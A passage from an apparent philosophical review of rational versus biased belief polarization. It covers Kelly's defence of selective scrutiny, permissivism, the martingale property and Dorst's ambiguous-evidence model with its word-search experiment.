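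If they had told each other about their explanations, the comparisons would have cancelled out, undoing the polarization and leaving them at their original 80% and 20%.

The support that evidence gives a hypothesis depends on which rival hypotheses a person knows of, which Kelly calls the "Key Epistemological Fact". His historical example is the argument that God must have designed living things because they suit their surroundings so well. When Darwin offered another explanation, this fit probably became weaker evidence for design, even for someone who had learned no new facts about animals and saw no reason to prefer Darwin's account.

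Bayes' rule determines how a person should divide probability among the hypotheses already on her list. It does not cover this kind of change, in which she thinks of a new hypothesis. When Nils lowered his ratio from 1.6 to 1.2, he was revising the model to which he would apply the rule. Kelly mentions that Hilary Putnam raised this problem in the 1960s against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction, and that philosophers have disagreed about whether a probabilistic theory can solve it. Kelly's defence covers such cases, which the models of Jern and colleagues leave out.

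### Whether the order of evidence matters

Kelly also objects that dogmatism violates the principle that the order in which we get evidence should not affect what we believe. A dogmatist with no initial opinion who consulted his two equally reliable authorities would believe the first and dismiss the second as misleading. If she understood her own habits, she would have to admit that she would believe the opposite had she consulted them in the other order.

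He raises the same objection to Lord and colleagues, who allowed that someone with a well-founded view may give more credence to studies that agree with it. Kelly calls this a modest form of dogmatism, because it discounts contrary evidence without ignoring it. If one person happened to find the favourable studies first and another the unfavourable ones, each would form a justified belief and discount the studies that conflicted with it, so the two would end up with different beliefs on the same evidence.

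Selective scrutiny seems open to this objection too. If Nils had begun with no opinion and read the favourable comparison first, he might instead have looked for other explanations of the unfavourable one. Kelly replies that "evidence" has a narrow sense, which covers data such as murder rates, and a broad sense, which covers everything a person is aware of that affects what she is justified in believing, including the hypotheses she has thought of. The order of reading can affect which hypotheses occur to Nils, and so what broad evidence he has, but what that evidence supports does not depend on how he got it.

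This preserves the principle, and Kelly's defence does not need permissivism, since Mara and Nils may each hold the only degree of belief that their own broad evidence supports. The drawback is that two people who have read exactly the same studies will hardly ever have the same evidence.

Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, objects that on Kelly's account the evidence changes every time people notice something, whereas people ordinarily say that they can study one body of evidence and discover surprising things in it. Westfall prefers to say that the order principle applies only to ideal reasoners, who never overlook anything. People with limited time would do worse by trying to obey it, because they would either waste effort on straightforward evidence or miss flaws in doubtful evidence. On either account, Mara and Nils can read the same studies and reasonably disagree,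 so the choice between the accounts matters little for the present question.

### A Bayesian who also judges her sources

Bayesians also trust a study less when it conflicts with what they already believe. But the order argument doesn't count against them if they update on the claim and on the quality of the studies together.

Suppose a reader starts at 50% for deterrence and initially gives each of the two studies a one-in-three chance of being sound, as in the earlier example. She reads the pro-deterrence study and rises to 67%. When she then reads the anti-deterrence study, she gives it only a 25% chance of being sound, because it conflicts with her new belief. This resembles the modest dogmatism that Kelly criticizes, except that the conflict also gives her reason to doubt the first study, and she lowers its chance of being sound from 33% to 25%. Her belief in deterrence returns to 50%.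 She would have ended with the same beliefs if she had read the studies in the other order.

The order does matter if she rates the new study first and then treats the rating as settled. She rates the anti-deterrence study 25% likely to be sound, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3/5 and lowers her confidence in deterrence from 67% to only 55%. In the other order she would end at 45%. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine so often disagree about the experts as well. Kelly's objection therefore holds against people who pre-screen, and against Lord and colleagues if they meant to allow pre-screening.

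To avoid the mistake, a person must be willing to go back over old evidence. Hana, for example, came to trust the campaigners' laboratory because it agreed with her about one river, and then relied on it to raise her confidence about another from 50% to 70%. If the reports on the second river had come first, she would have stayed at 50% about it until the laboratories disagreed about the first river. She would then have risen to 70% about the second, even though no one had reported new test results for it.

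In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén defends this sort of distrust more generally. If someone disagrees with me about one topic, then from my point of view they have reasoned badly or have misleading evidence. Someone with either problem on one topic is at least slightly more likely to have it on others, so I have some reason to trust them less there too. The order in which I consider the topics need not matter, as long as I remember who said what and can revise my earlier conclusions.

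### Kelly's two-part verdict

Kelly separates whether a person should look harder at unwelcome evidence from what she should believe afterwards. How long she should spend on a study is a practical matter and may depend on whether she has a plane to catch, but that has no bearing on how confident she should be in the study's conclusion.

On the practical question, he compares her with scientists, who put far more effort into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for results the accepted theory already explains. Few people would call this unreasonable. He concedes that a mature scientific theory may have earned a standing that one person's outlook has not. In Westfall's more everyday example, someone who knows that a friend is kind should look more carefully at a report of unkindness than at a report of kindness, because the report of unkindness is more likely to be misleading.

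According to Kelly, a person who does not know about selective scrutiny can be reasonable in believing what her evidence supports, even though that evidence is a biased sample of what she would otherwise have had. Suppose everything I know about Leopold comes from someone who passes on only the bad news about him. If I have no reason to suspect this, I am not unreasonable to think badly of Leopold, but when I find out, I should revise my opinion. In the same way, people who learn how selective scrutiny works, including Kelly's readers, should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

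He is not fully comfortable with the first part. He thinks people may hesitate to call a selective reader reasonable because she produces the bias herself, whereas my informant is someone else. He is more worried about opinions that people pick up in childhood and keep. Someone may admit that her original reasons were poor but say that she now has much better ones. However, she may have those reasons, and lack others, because she has held the belief for so long.

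Kelly does not say how large the correction should be. Suppose half of all studies have a serious flaw. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 80% of the time and flawed ones 50%. A close reading catches 80% of flaws and a quick reading 20%. Mara, again starting at 80% confidence, reads an unwelcome study closely and finds a flaw, so she gives it no weight. She reads a welcome study quickly and finds no flaw. If she treats it as though it had passed a close reading, its likelihood ratio is 3 and her confidence rises to 92%. If she allows for her quick reading, the ratio is 2 and her confidence rises to 89%. The correction reduces her gain, but she may still become more confident because she has found a real flaw only in the unwelcome study.

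Westfall rejects the second part of the verdict. People who recognize that they have polarized over vaccines or climate change, for example, need not become less confident if they have good reason to think the other side's arguments are poor. Whether they should depends on the arguments and how credible their sources are, not on the pattern of how opinions have moved. If other people reason the same way from evidence that truly supports the opposite view, Westfall thinks it more plausible that they are doing their best in unfortunate circumstances than that they should lower their confidence.

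The two positions are closer than they look. If Mara had begun at 99% on strong independent evidence, the correction would have left her at 99.5% instead of 99.7%, which hardly matters. The correction matters much more for someone whose confidence comes mostly from studies she has read with uneven care. Westfall is right that polarization alone does not show how much to correct, but that does not give someone who knows she skimmed the studies she agreed with a reason to treat them as checked.

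### Flaws that a reader could have found

In *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, McWilliams (2021) accepts Kelly's description of how people polarize but denies that the resulting beliefs are justified. Both argue from evidentialism, the view that a person's evidence determines what she is justified in believing, but they disagree about what counts as her evidence.

As Westfall reports the argument, McWilliams introduces the idea of a motivated defeater, a reason to doubt a piece of evidence that a person could find by thinking more about the evidence she already has, but misses because she has no motive to do so. McWilliams counts it as part of her evidence anyway. Mara knew about the retired people and could have seen that they might explain the low murder rate. If that explanation was already part of her evidence, she was not justified in raising her confidence to 86%.

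To support this, McWilliams compares a selective reader with someone who merely hears the reader's conclusion from her and has no reason to doubt her. The listener seems justified in believing the conclusion, but the reader does not. McWilliams thinks the best explanation is that only the reader has the motivated defeater. She also warns that a person who keeps reading selectively could become very confident by shallowly considering bad evidence.

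Westfall's best reply is that the idea has no natural limit. With enough motivation a person might find almost any flaw, so nobody who had overlooked one, however subtle, would be justified. Westfall suggests requiring a minimum of scrutiny instead, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Errol Lord. In one, a man reading a magazine doesn't take in what his wife has just told him, that she cannot pick up their son. In the other, a fact is written on a slip of paper inside a book on his shelf. He is in a position to know what his wife said, but not what is on the slip. Westfall thinks that some overlooked flaws are like the wife's remark and others like the slip of paper, but offers no rule for telling them apart.

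The reply shows that not every flaw should count, but many ordinary cases still support McWilliams. A reader who has just rejected one study because it compared too few states can quickly check how many the other compared. If she doesn't, the flaw she misses is more like the wife's remark.

McWilliams (2021) argues in the handbook chapter *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* that evidentialism does not condemn beliefs that people form by gathering and processing evidence in biased ways, although they seem intuitively objectionable. Kelly could welcome that result, but someone who trusts the intuition more could take it as a reason to doubt evidentialism.

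### Scrutiny with a closed mind

In *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, Myers objects that Kelly's defence covers too much. Scrutiny is virtuous only if the unwelcome evidence has a real chance of lowering the reader's confidence. It is vicious when the reader goes through the evidence and believes she has given it a fair hearing but had already made up her mind.

Myers finds three faults in dogmatism and argues that vicious scrutiny shares them. In both, a person cuts herself off from information that might have changed her mind, does not use all the evidence she has, and can predict which evidence she will reject knowing only which side it favours.

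Kelly could answer that his defence applies only when the flaw is real, and that the reader's motive then doesn't matter. He mentions Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find flaws in the arguments that people lack knowledge and free will. If Nozick found a real flaw in one of these arguments, he had as good a reason to reject it as someone who found the same flaw but had hoped the argument would succeed.

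This reply to Myers works only when the reader finds a real flaw. If Mara reads an unwelcome study closely and finds no flaw, the numbers used earlier give a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and her confidence should fall from 80% to 57%. That 23-point drop is much larger than the 9 points she gains from a welcome study she reads quickly. If she would have stayed at 80% however well the unwelcome study held up, her scrutiny was vicious in Myers's sense, even if she later finds a real flaw in another study.

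### People who cannot remember everything

A person who wants to correct for selective reading, or to revise her trust in a source, has to remember a lot about her evidence. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) ask what happens when memory is limited. They simulate groups of 50 agents who debate a single question. There are 500 reasons, each with a fixed weight for or against, and the agents agree on the weights. An agent's belief is the total weight of the reasons she remembers on one side minus the total on the other. At each step, a random agent tells everyone one of her reasons.

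In the main simulations, agents with limited memory can hold only seven reasons, so they must forget one when an eighth arrives. Singer and colleagues compare three rules for forgetting against a baseline of unlimited memory. In one version the agents only talk to each other, and in the other each agent also receives a random reason from the world at every step. The step counts are averages.

| What the agents forget | Talking only | With new reasons from the world |
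|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same reasons after about 61,000 steps | Same reasons after about 370 steps |
| A random reason | Same reasons after about 3,600 steps | No lasting agreement, but no opposed camps |
| The weakest reason | Same reasons after about 800 steps | Same reasons after 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against their overall view | Same reasons in only 36 of 1,000 runs | Two opposed camps in all 1,000 runs |

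Agents who follow the last rule, which Singer and colleagues call coherence-minded, usually split into two camps that grow further apart as views within each camp become more uniform. New information makes the split worse. Agents also polarized when they could remember 50 of 100 reasons instead of seven, in 68% of runs without outside information and 82% of runs with it.

Singer and colleagues argue that the rule is rational for agents with this limitation. They distinguish its followers from dogmatists because a coherence-minded agent adds the new reason to her total before deciding which side to favour, so a strong enough reason can change her mind.

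They also think that forgetting the weakest reason can be worse. Suppose Ada can remember at most four reasons at a time. She has two in favour of a claim, weighted 6 and 7, and two against, weighted 6 and 8, so she narrowly disbelieves it. A new reason in favour, weighted 5, makes the total 18 to 14, and she now believes the claim. But the new reason is the weakest, so she forgets it and goes back to disbelief. Just before forgetting it, she could see that she would soon have less evidence and an answer she now considers wrong.

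An anonymous reviewer gave Singer and colleagues a case that counts against the rule. Cada remembers seven reasons, which favour a claim by 14 to 13. She hears one more in its favour, with a weight of 0.5, and the rule makes her forget a reason against it with a weight of 6. Forgetting that reason raises the strength of her belief from 1.5 to 7.5. Singer and colleagues accept that the rule may give coherence too much importance and try two milder ones. Under the first, agents favour their own side only when they already have strong overall support. Groups still polarized in 68% of runs when they only talked, and in 88% when they also received new reasons. Under the second, agents count a reason for their side as twice as important as an equally strong reason against it, and the figures were 49% and 84%.

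A simpler remedy would be for agents to remember the total weight of their reasons. Ada could forget the reason with a weight of 5 and still remember that her reasons favoured the claim by 4. This would avoid both Ada's problem and Cada's. But in a debate, where people repeat themselves, an agent who has forgotten a reason may count it again when she hears it again. Still, people often remember a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, and agents who could do the same might polarize less.

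The coherence-minded rule also makes the order of evidence matter a great deal. Suppose an agent can remember only two reasons and hears four: two for a claim, with weights of 3 and 1, and two against it, with weights of 3 and 2. If she hears the two supporting reasons first, she forgets each opposing reason as it comes and ends with a total of 4 for the claim. If she hears the two opposing reasons first, she ends with a total of 5 against it. All four reasons would have counted against the claim by 1.

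Kelly's distinction offers her a partial defense, since in each order she believes what her remaining evidence supports. But the second part of his verdict also applies to her. If she knows how she forgets, she also knows that she has probably forgotten reasons on the other side, and she should not treat the ones she remembers as a fair sample.

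## Whether the priors and the predictable drift can be rational

Bayes' rule determines how a person should change her beliefs, but not which beliefs she should start with. Clara and Dan agreed on how to interpret seepage in the dam, but ended at 56% and 3% because they had started at 30% and 1%. If Dan had no good reason for the 1%, he seems to have no good reason for the 3% either, even if he updated correctly. This objection matters most when evidence is too weak or scarce to make the influence of the priors negligible.

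### Uniqueness and permissivism

If uniqueness is true and Clara and Dan share all their evidence, the objection succeeds against at least one of them. *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* traces the usual statement of uniqueness through the philosopher Roger White to Richard Feldman. Uniqueness concerns a person's total evidence, so it doesn't imply that either Clara or Dan is irrational if she has read engineering reports that he hasn't.

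Permissivists differ over how much variation they allow. A cautious permissivist might let two people with the same evidence hold somewhat different degrees of belief, but not let one believe a claim while the other disbelieves it. This position is hard to keep. Suppose it allows one person a prior of 20% that the dam will fail and another a prior of 30%. Everyone agrees on what the report of seepage means, and it raises these to 43% and 56%. One person now thinks the dam will probably hold, and the other thinks it will probably fail.

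White argued in 2005 that if the same evidence permitted opposite beliefs, holding either one would be arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. If she took a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random, she would be sure to get a permitted belief, but the pill would have no tendency to lead her to the truth. If weighing the evidence is no better than taking the pill, it is hard to see why she should weigh it, or why she should trust the belief she already has.

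In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism by appealing to epistemic standards, a person's general way of getting from evidence to belief. People can have different standards, and each person thinks her own are more likely to lead to the truth. The juror therefore has a reason to refuse the pill, because half the time it would give her the conclusion that is less likely to be true by her own standards.

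Clara and Dan can each use numbers to show why they have no reason to switch to the other's estimate. Suppose the penalty for an estimate is its squared distance from the truth, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. By her own probabilities, Clara expects a penalty of 0.21 if she keeps her 30% and 0.29 if she switches to Dan's 1%. By his, Dan expects 0.01 if he keeps his estimate and 0.09 if he switches to hers.

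But every coherent person gets this result, even someone who is 99% sure of a conspiracy theory for no reason, because the calculation starts from the probability in question. Schoenfield's reply explains why Clara need not regard her view as arbitrary. It does not show that 30% and 1% are both reasonable estimates for this dam. A permissivist who thinks some coherent priors are unreasonable needs a separate argument that these two are reasonable.

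Schoenfield also uses permissivism to ease a worry about irrelevant influences, such as the school a person went to. If Clara learns that she would have begun at 1% had she trained where Dan did, she may keep her 30%, as long as both starting points were permitted. This would not hold if she learned that her teachers had left her bad at judging dams.

Uniqueness also has the drawback that, when careful and thoughtful people review the same evidence and disagree, its defenders must say that at least one of them has misjudged it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen called it a "fact of epistemic life" that such disagreements can occur. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* examines this drawback but argues that, in many philosophical disputes, permissivism is less respectful of the people who disagree than it seems.

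It is unclear how much the answer matters. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. Both sides can agree that Clara and Dan are coherent, that they updated correctly and that their estimates cannot both be close to the truth. The two sides then disagree only about whether to call both Clara and Dan rational.

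Economists have a similar dispute about whether rational people must share a prior. In many of their models, people do share one and disagree only because they have received different information. John Harsanyi defended this assumption in the 1960s, and Robert Aumann used it to prove that people who fully know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. In a 1995 review, Stephen Morris denied that rationality requires a common prior. The standard theory of choice derives each person's probabilities from that person's own preferences, just as it derives tastes, and economists allow tastes to differ. Defenders of the assumption worry that an economist who could choose any priors for people could explain almost anything. That is a good reason to use different priors sparingly in a model, but it doesn't show that Clara or Dan has made a mistake.

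| View | If Clara and Dan have exactly the same evidence |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness | At most one of them is rational |
| Permissivism | Both may be, if their evidence permits 30% and 1% |
| Rationality requires a common prior | At least one has made a mistake |
| Coherence is enough | Both are rational, and so is someone who began at 99% |

### Why a standard Bayesian cannot foresee her own drift

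Even people with defensible priors may have been able to predict which way their beliefs would move. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view yet, but he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction at Oxford and reject it at Harvard, even though choosing Oxford gave him no evidence that the distinction was sound.

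A standard Bayesian could not be in this position, because of the martingale property: her present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If $e$ runs over the findings that might come in, the proof takes two lines:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(H\text{ and }e)$$

$$\sum_e P(H\text{ and }e)=P(H)$$

The first line follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the findings will come in.

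Ben, for example, gives a 20% probability to the claim that the coin favours heads, and so gives the next toss a 40% chance of landing heads. His probability for the claim will rise to 33% if the toss lands heads and fall to 11% if it lands tails. His expected probability after the toss is 0.4 × 33.3% + 0.6 × 11.1% = 20%, the same as it is now.

The rule still allows a person to be fairly sure which way her credence will move. Suppose inspectors find seepage in 60% of the dams that go on to fail and in 20% of the rest. Clara then gives a 68% chance to a clean report, which would lower her credence that the dam will fail from 30% to 18%. The 32% chance of a rise to 56% exactly balances this, so she cannot expect her credence to fall on average.

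The rule also allows people's beliefs to polarize once they have seen the evidence. Before Alice and Bob looked at the chessboard, each thought there was a 53% chance that white was ahead. When they saw that it was, their opinions about Smith moved further apart. If black had been ahead, Alice's confidence that Smith was the better player would have fallen from 60% to 44%, and Bob's would have risen from 40% to 56%. A colleague who had already seen the board could have predicted that they would polarize, but neither Alice nor Bob could have expected beforehand to become more confident in their own view.

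### What each person can expect of the other

The martingale property limits only how a person can expect her own beliefs to change. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) work out how she should expect someone else's beliefs to change.

Ann is 80% confident that the coin favours heads, so she gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss. Ben's confidence would be 33.3% after heads and 11.1% after tails, so she expects it to average 0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 11.1%, or about 24%. Ben expects his own confidence to stay the same on average, but he expects Ann's to fall from 80% to about 76%. Each thinks the evidence will probably move the other slightly towards their own view. If someone were about to reveal the coin's bias, Ann would expect Ben's confidence to average 80%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will become certain the coin favours heads.

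Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds generally for two people who know each other's priors and agree about how probable each signal is in each state. If Anne's average estimate $m_A$ is below Bob's average $m_B$, then

$$m_A\;\leq\;E_A[\text{Bob's average after the better test}]\;\leq\;E_A[\text{Bob's average after the worse test}]\;\leq\;m_B$$

where $E_A$ is Anne's expectation. The better test is more informative in the sense that the worse one is a garbled version of it. When there are only two states, nothing more is necessary. With three or more, higher signals must always favour higher states, and Bob's probability for a state divided by Anne's must never fall as the state gets higher.

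In the familiar model with normal distributions, Bob's new mean is a weighted average of his old mean $m_B$ and the signal, with weight $\alpha$ on the signal. Anne expects the signal to equal her own mean $m_A$, so she expects Bob's new mean to be $(1-\alpha)m_B+\alpha m_A$. A better test has a larger $\alpha$, so she expects it to move him closer to her mean.

So, under the same conditions, both people expect the gap between their averages to shrink or stay the same. Clara and Dan start 29 percentage points apart. A report of seepage would widen that gap, but Clara expects it to be 28.7 points on average after the inspection, and Dan expects 24.5.

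The expected direction of movement can fail when higher signals do not always favour higher states, and Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) give such a case in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior*. The medium stimulus can also produce one. Suppose Erin had begun with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the small, medium and large stimulus, for an average of 1.6. She would have given the medium stimulus a 56% chance of failing. Felix's average would go from 2.30 to 2.48 after a failure and to 2.12 after a success, so she would have expected it to end at about 2.32, slightly further from her own.

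People with different background theories can also expect to disagree more. Alice and Bob begin 20 points apart, and both expect to be about 32 points apart, on average, after looking at the board. If Alice had been 90% confident in Smith, she would even have expected Bob to move away from her view, from 40% to 37%, because she would have thought that white was probably ahead and that Bob would misread the board. A standard Bayesian can therefore expect other people, but not herself, to drift away from what she believes is true.

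### Whether people really foresee their own drift

Dorst thinks people can often predict how their opinions will shift. Someone with an unexplained pain can predict that an hour of searching online will leave her more worried, and someone about to read only alarming reports about the climate can predict that she will raise her estimate of future extreme weather. A critic might say that these people should correct for the expected shift, as Kelly advises people to do with selective scrutiny. If they corrected for it perfectly, their opinions would no longer drift predictably.

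In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst bases his argument on the way political opinions cluster. Suppose Nathan has no political views, and is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is also 50% confident that they are both true or both false. But he knows that most people accept both or reject both. Suppose he gives a 40% chance to becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance to becoming at least 70% confident that both are false. His expected future confidence that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 70% = 56%, which is higher than his current 50% and so breaks the martingale property.

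Nathan could avoid this if he already thought that whichever party is right about abortion is probably right about guns. Dorst answers with a more general proof. It assumes that Nathan expects his later opinions on the two claims to be positively correlated, and that he does not expect to come to see the claims themselves as less positively correlated than he does now. The second assumption is not obvious. If Nathan now links the claims because one party may be right about both, then deciding which party is right removes much of the link, and he can foresee this without believing anything strange.

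Still, he would have to see a strong link between the two claims from the start. Suppose he expects to end up either 85% confident in both or 15% confident in both, with equal probability, and to see no connection between them by then. To satisfy the martingale property, he must already be about 75% sure that the claims are either both true or both false. Few people without political opinions are likely to think that.

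The evidence that particular surroundings change people is weaker. Dorst cites a study in which 30.3% of students became more liberal at college and 16.8% became more conservative. A reader replied that liberals may choose to go to college, so college may have had less effect than it seems. Cohen's story avoids this problem if he really had no leaning before he chose.

### Evidence that is hard to read

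Dorst accepts that people break the martingale property but denies that this makes them irrational. He blames ambiguous evidence, which he defines as evidence that makes it rational to be unsure how confident one ought to be. (Baliga and colleagues use "ambiguity" in a different sense.)

His main example is a word search. Haley sees a string such as `P_A_ET` and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word completes it. She gets a string that can be completed if a fair coin lands heads, and one that can't if it lands tails. If she finds "planet", she knows she should be certain of heads. If she finds nothing, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and so whether she ought to be more confident of heads than she is.

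Suppose Haley finds half of the words that exist. A standard Bayesian would treat every failure to find a word the same way and lower her confidence that the string contains one to 1/3. Dorst supposes that strings containing a word also look more word-like. When a string looks word-like, Haley should become more confident that it contains a word, although she cannot be sure that she has noticed the likeness.

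| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian's confidence in heads | Haley's rational confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Haley's confidence moves towards the truth in every case, but it moves further when there is a word. So before she starts, she should expect to end at 58% on average, although she knows the coin is fair.

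To show that this can be rational, Dorst uses a test called the value of evidence. An update passes if, beforehand, the person would be willing to let her later self make any decision for her. This is equivalent to expecting the update not to make her less accurate about anything, and it also means nobody can offer her bets before and after the update that guarantee her a loss. The word search passes this test, and Haley's expected squared error falls from 0.25 before the search to 0.08 after it, compared with 0.17 after it for the standard Bayesian.

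Dorst proves that if people can always tell what it is rational for them to believe, an update passes this test exactly when it obeys the martingale property. If they cannot always tell, some updates pass the test but violate the property. Baliga et al. and Singer et al. also describe people whose beliefs drift predictably, but Dorst says the updates in their models fail the test.

One objection is that the comparison with the standard Bayesian is unfair, because Haley responds differently when there is no word than when there is one she fails to find, while the standard Bayesian has to treat these cases alike. If Haley can distinguish them at all, perhaps she should do so with certainty. In the table, a rational confidence of 2/3 occurs only when there is a word, so if she knew that 2/3 was the rational response, she could infer that the coin had landed heads. Dorst replies that she may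 know how confident she is without knowing whether she should be that confident. Requiring her to know this assumes that evidence is never ambiguous.

The philosopher Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst's, argued that evidence cannot be ambiguous because ambiguity would make predictable drift possible. Dorst instead accepts that evidence can be ambiguous and concludes that predictable drift can be rational. His proof shows that such drift is consistent with a demanding standard of rationality, but whether people's hunches are good enough to meet that standard is an empirical question.

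### The word-search experiment

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant judged four coin tosses. Half the participants did word searches, in which a string containing a word meant heads for one group (the Headsers) and tails for the other (the Tailsers). Everyone doing searches saw two strings with a word and two without.

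The other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which tested whether people drift only because they react too little to weak evidence. For a Headser in this group, heads meant that the urn held one black and one non-black marble, and tails meant that both were non-black. A black marble proved heads and a non-black one was weak evidence for tails, but there was little doubt about how to respond to either. Each participant saw one black marble and three non-black ones, so a perfect Bayesian would have averaged 50%.

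| Average confidence in heads afterwards | Headsers | Tailsers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was clearly larger for the word searches, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 points for the difference between the two gaps. As the theory predicts, strings with a word moved people towards the truth, and strings without one left their average close to 50%. The Headsers who searched for words were not reliably more confident than those who saw marbles, so one of Dorst's six main predictions did not reach statistical significance.

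Dorst also tested for the hunches directly. If Haley's model is right, people who find no word in a string should still be 67% confident that there is one when there is, and 33% confident when there isn't. Among participants who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many who said they had found a word were not very confident of it, so Dorst then counted only people who reported 100% confidence as having found one. The averages for everyone else were 52% and 45%, a statistically significant difference. But he had not planned this analysis, and it counts anyone who found a word and cautiously reported 95% as having found nothing, which alone would raise the average for strings with a word.

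A simpler explanation also fits the main result. Suppose people find 80% of the words but think they find only half. When they find nothing, their confidence that there is a word drops to 1/3, though it should drop to 1/6. Their average confidence is then 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 60%, which is close to what the participants reported. These people misjudge their own skill, but they have no ambiguous evidence in Dorst's sense and would not expect to drift. The marbles do not rule this out, because participants knew exactly what was in the urns. Dorst acknowledges that the experiment shows only that he could predict the drift, not that the participants could.

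### From a small drift to firm opposition

Dorst gets from a drift of 8 points on one coin to two people who are sure of opposite things by repeating the search with many coins. Suppose Haley and Thomas, a Tailser, both start out 46% confident that more than half of 100 coins landed heads. Haley does 100 searches, 50 of the coins land heads, and she finds 25 words. She ends up certain that 25 coins landed heads, two thirds confident of heads on another 25, and one third confident on the other 50. She therefore estimates that 58 coins landed heads and is about 97% sure that more than half did. Thomas, who does equally well in his searches, estimates 42 heads and is about 2% sure that more than half the coins landed heads.

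The value of evidence as defined so far would rule this out, because a person who values each of a series of updates must also value the whole series. Dorst therefore weakens the test, so that an update needs to be valuable only for the questions a person should care about, which here are how the searches went and how the coins landed. After each search, Haley forgets the letters and can no longer tell whether the string looked word-like, so she has nothing better to go on than the confidence she ended with. Dorst proves that every step can pass the weaker test even though Haley can be arbitrarily confident in advance that enough searches will make her almost certain that most of the coins landed heads.

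He compares this to a tragedy in stages. Each search looks worthwhile when she comes to it, but at the start she would expect the full series to make her less accurate about whether most of the coins landed heads. He also conjectures that the drift would be impossible if each step had to be valuable for a wider question that includes what it is rational for her to believe.

Haley could avoid the mistake by counting. If she ignored her hunches and remembered only that she had found 25 words, she would give each of the other 75 coins a 1/3 chance of heads and estimate 50 heads in all, which is correct. She would be less accurate about individual coins but much more accurate about the total. Dorst replies that she has no rational way to lower her final confidence, since she doesn't know which coins she is wrong about. But she doesn't need to know that to follow a rule she adopted at the start,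 when she could see that it would serve her better. So his defence works if being rational means taking the best step at each moment, but it is much weaker if being rational also means sticking to a good policy.

### Whether the model covers both sides

In the coin example, Haley and Thomas are in similar positions, since each is better at recognizing evidence that points one way. Dorst thinks real disputes can work similarly. In the debate over gun ownership, for example, people learn to find flaws in studies that go against the views of those they live among.

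In one of his examples, a reader is 25% confident that guns increase safety and examines a study that says they do. If she finds a flaw, she drops to 20%. If she misses a flaw, she should end at about 23%, and if the study has none, at about 27%. She expects to end at 24% on average, so each study moves her only slightly.

On this account, unlike Kelly's, a reader who knows that she reads selectively need not correct for it. She may be right to examine the unwelcome study first because she is more likely to find any flaw it contains, just as an American may be right to choose a word search in American English over one in British English because she is more likely to find the words. In simulations of this account, people who always chose the study they expected to improve their accuracy most polarized if one group was better at finding flaws in one side's studies and the other group was better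 at finding flaws in the other side's.

Arguments may have the same effect before people have acquired any such skill. Dorst suggests that good arguments are usually easier to recognize as good than bad arguments are to recognize as bad. Someone who hears mostly one side's arguments would then drift towards that side. In his example, a single argument raises a listener's confidence from 50% to 53% on average.

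The model applies to both sides only if the flaws they find are real. Haley never finds a word that isn't there, but people can easily convince themselves that a sound study is flawed. If one side's criticisms are mostly right and the other's are mostly imaginary, the model applies only to the first side. Both sides' criticisms can be right, since the studies for and against may all have flaws, but we can find out only by examining the studies.

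Dorst says that Haley and Thomas could reduce their disagreement, but not remove it, by sharing the words they found. In his model the reduction is very small. If they compare complete lists for the 100 coins and update correctly, Haley's estimate falls only from 58.3 heads to 57.5, and Thomas's rises from 41.7 to 42.5. The words Thomas found prove that 25 of the coins landed tails, but his failure to find words for the rest makes Haley more confident that those landed heads.

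## What experiments show about rational and biased divergence

Dorst could compare his participants' confidence with the right answer, because a coin toss had determined whether each string contained a word. Experimenters who study real disputes usually can't make this comparison. They record what people believe before and after reading something, but not how probable those people thought the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Without those probabilities, experimenters can't always distinguish a Bayesian with unusual background beliefs from a biased reasoner, because both can give the same answers.

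Bayes' rule itself creates the problem. If a person begins at probability $p$ and ends at $q$, and neither is 0 or 1, there is always a likelihood ratio that would have taken her from one to the other:

$$L=\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

Suppose Olga goes from 70% to 80% confidence that the death penalty deters murder after reading a study, while Pavel goes from 30% to 20% after reading the same study. Olga's change follows Bayes' rule if she thinks the study favours deterrence by a likelihood ratio of 12 to 7, and Pavel's does if he thinks it counts against deterrence by the same ratio. We can't tell from their four answers whether they had background beliefs that gave the study these meanings or believed what they wanted to believe.

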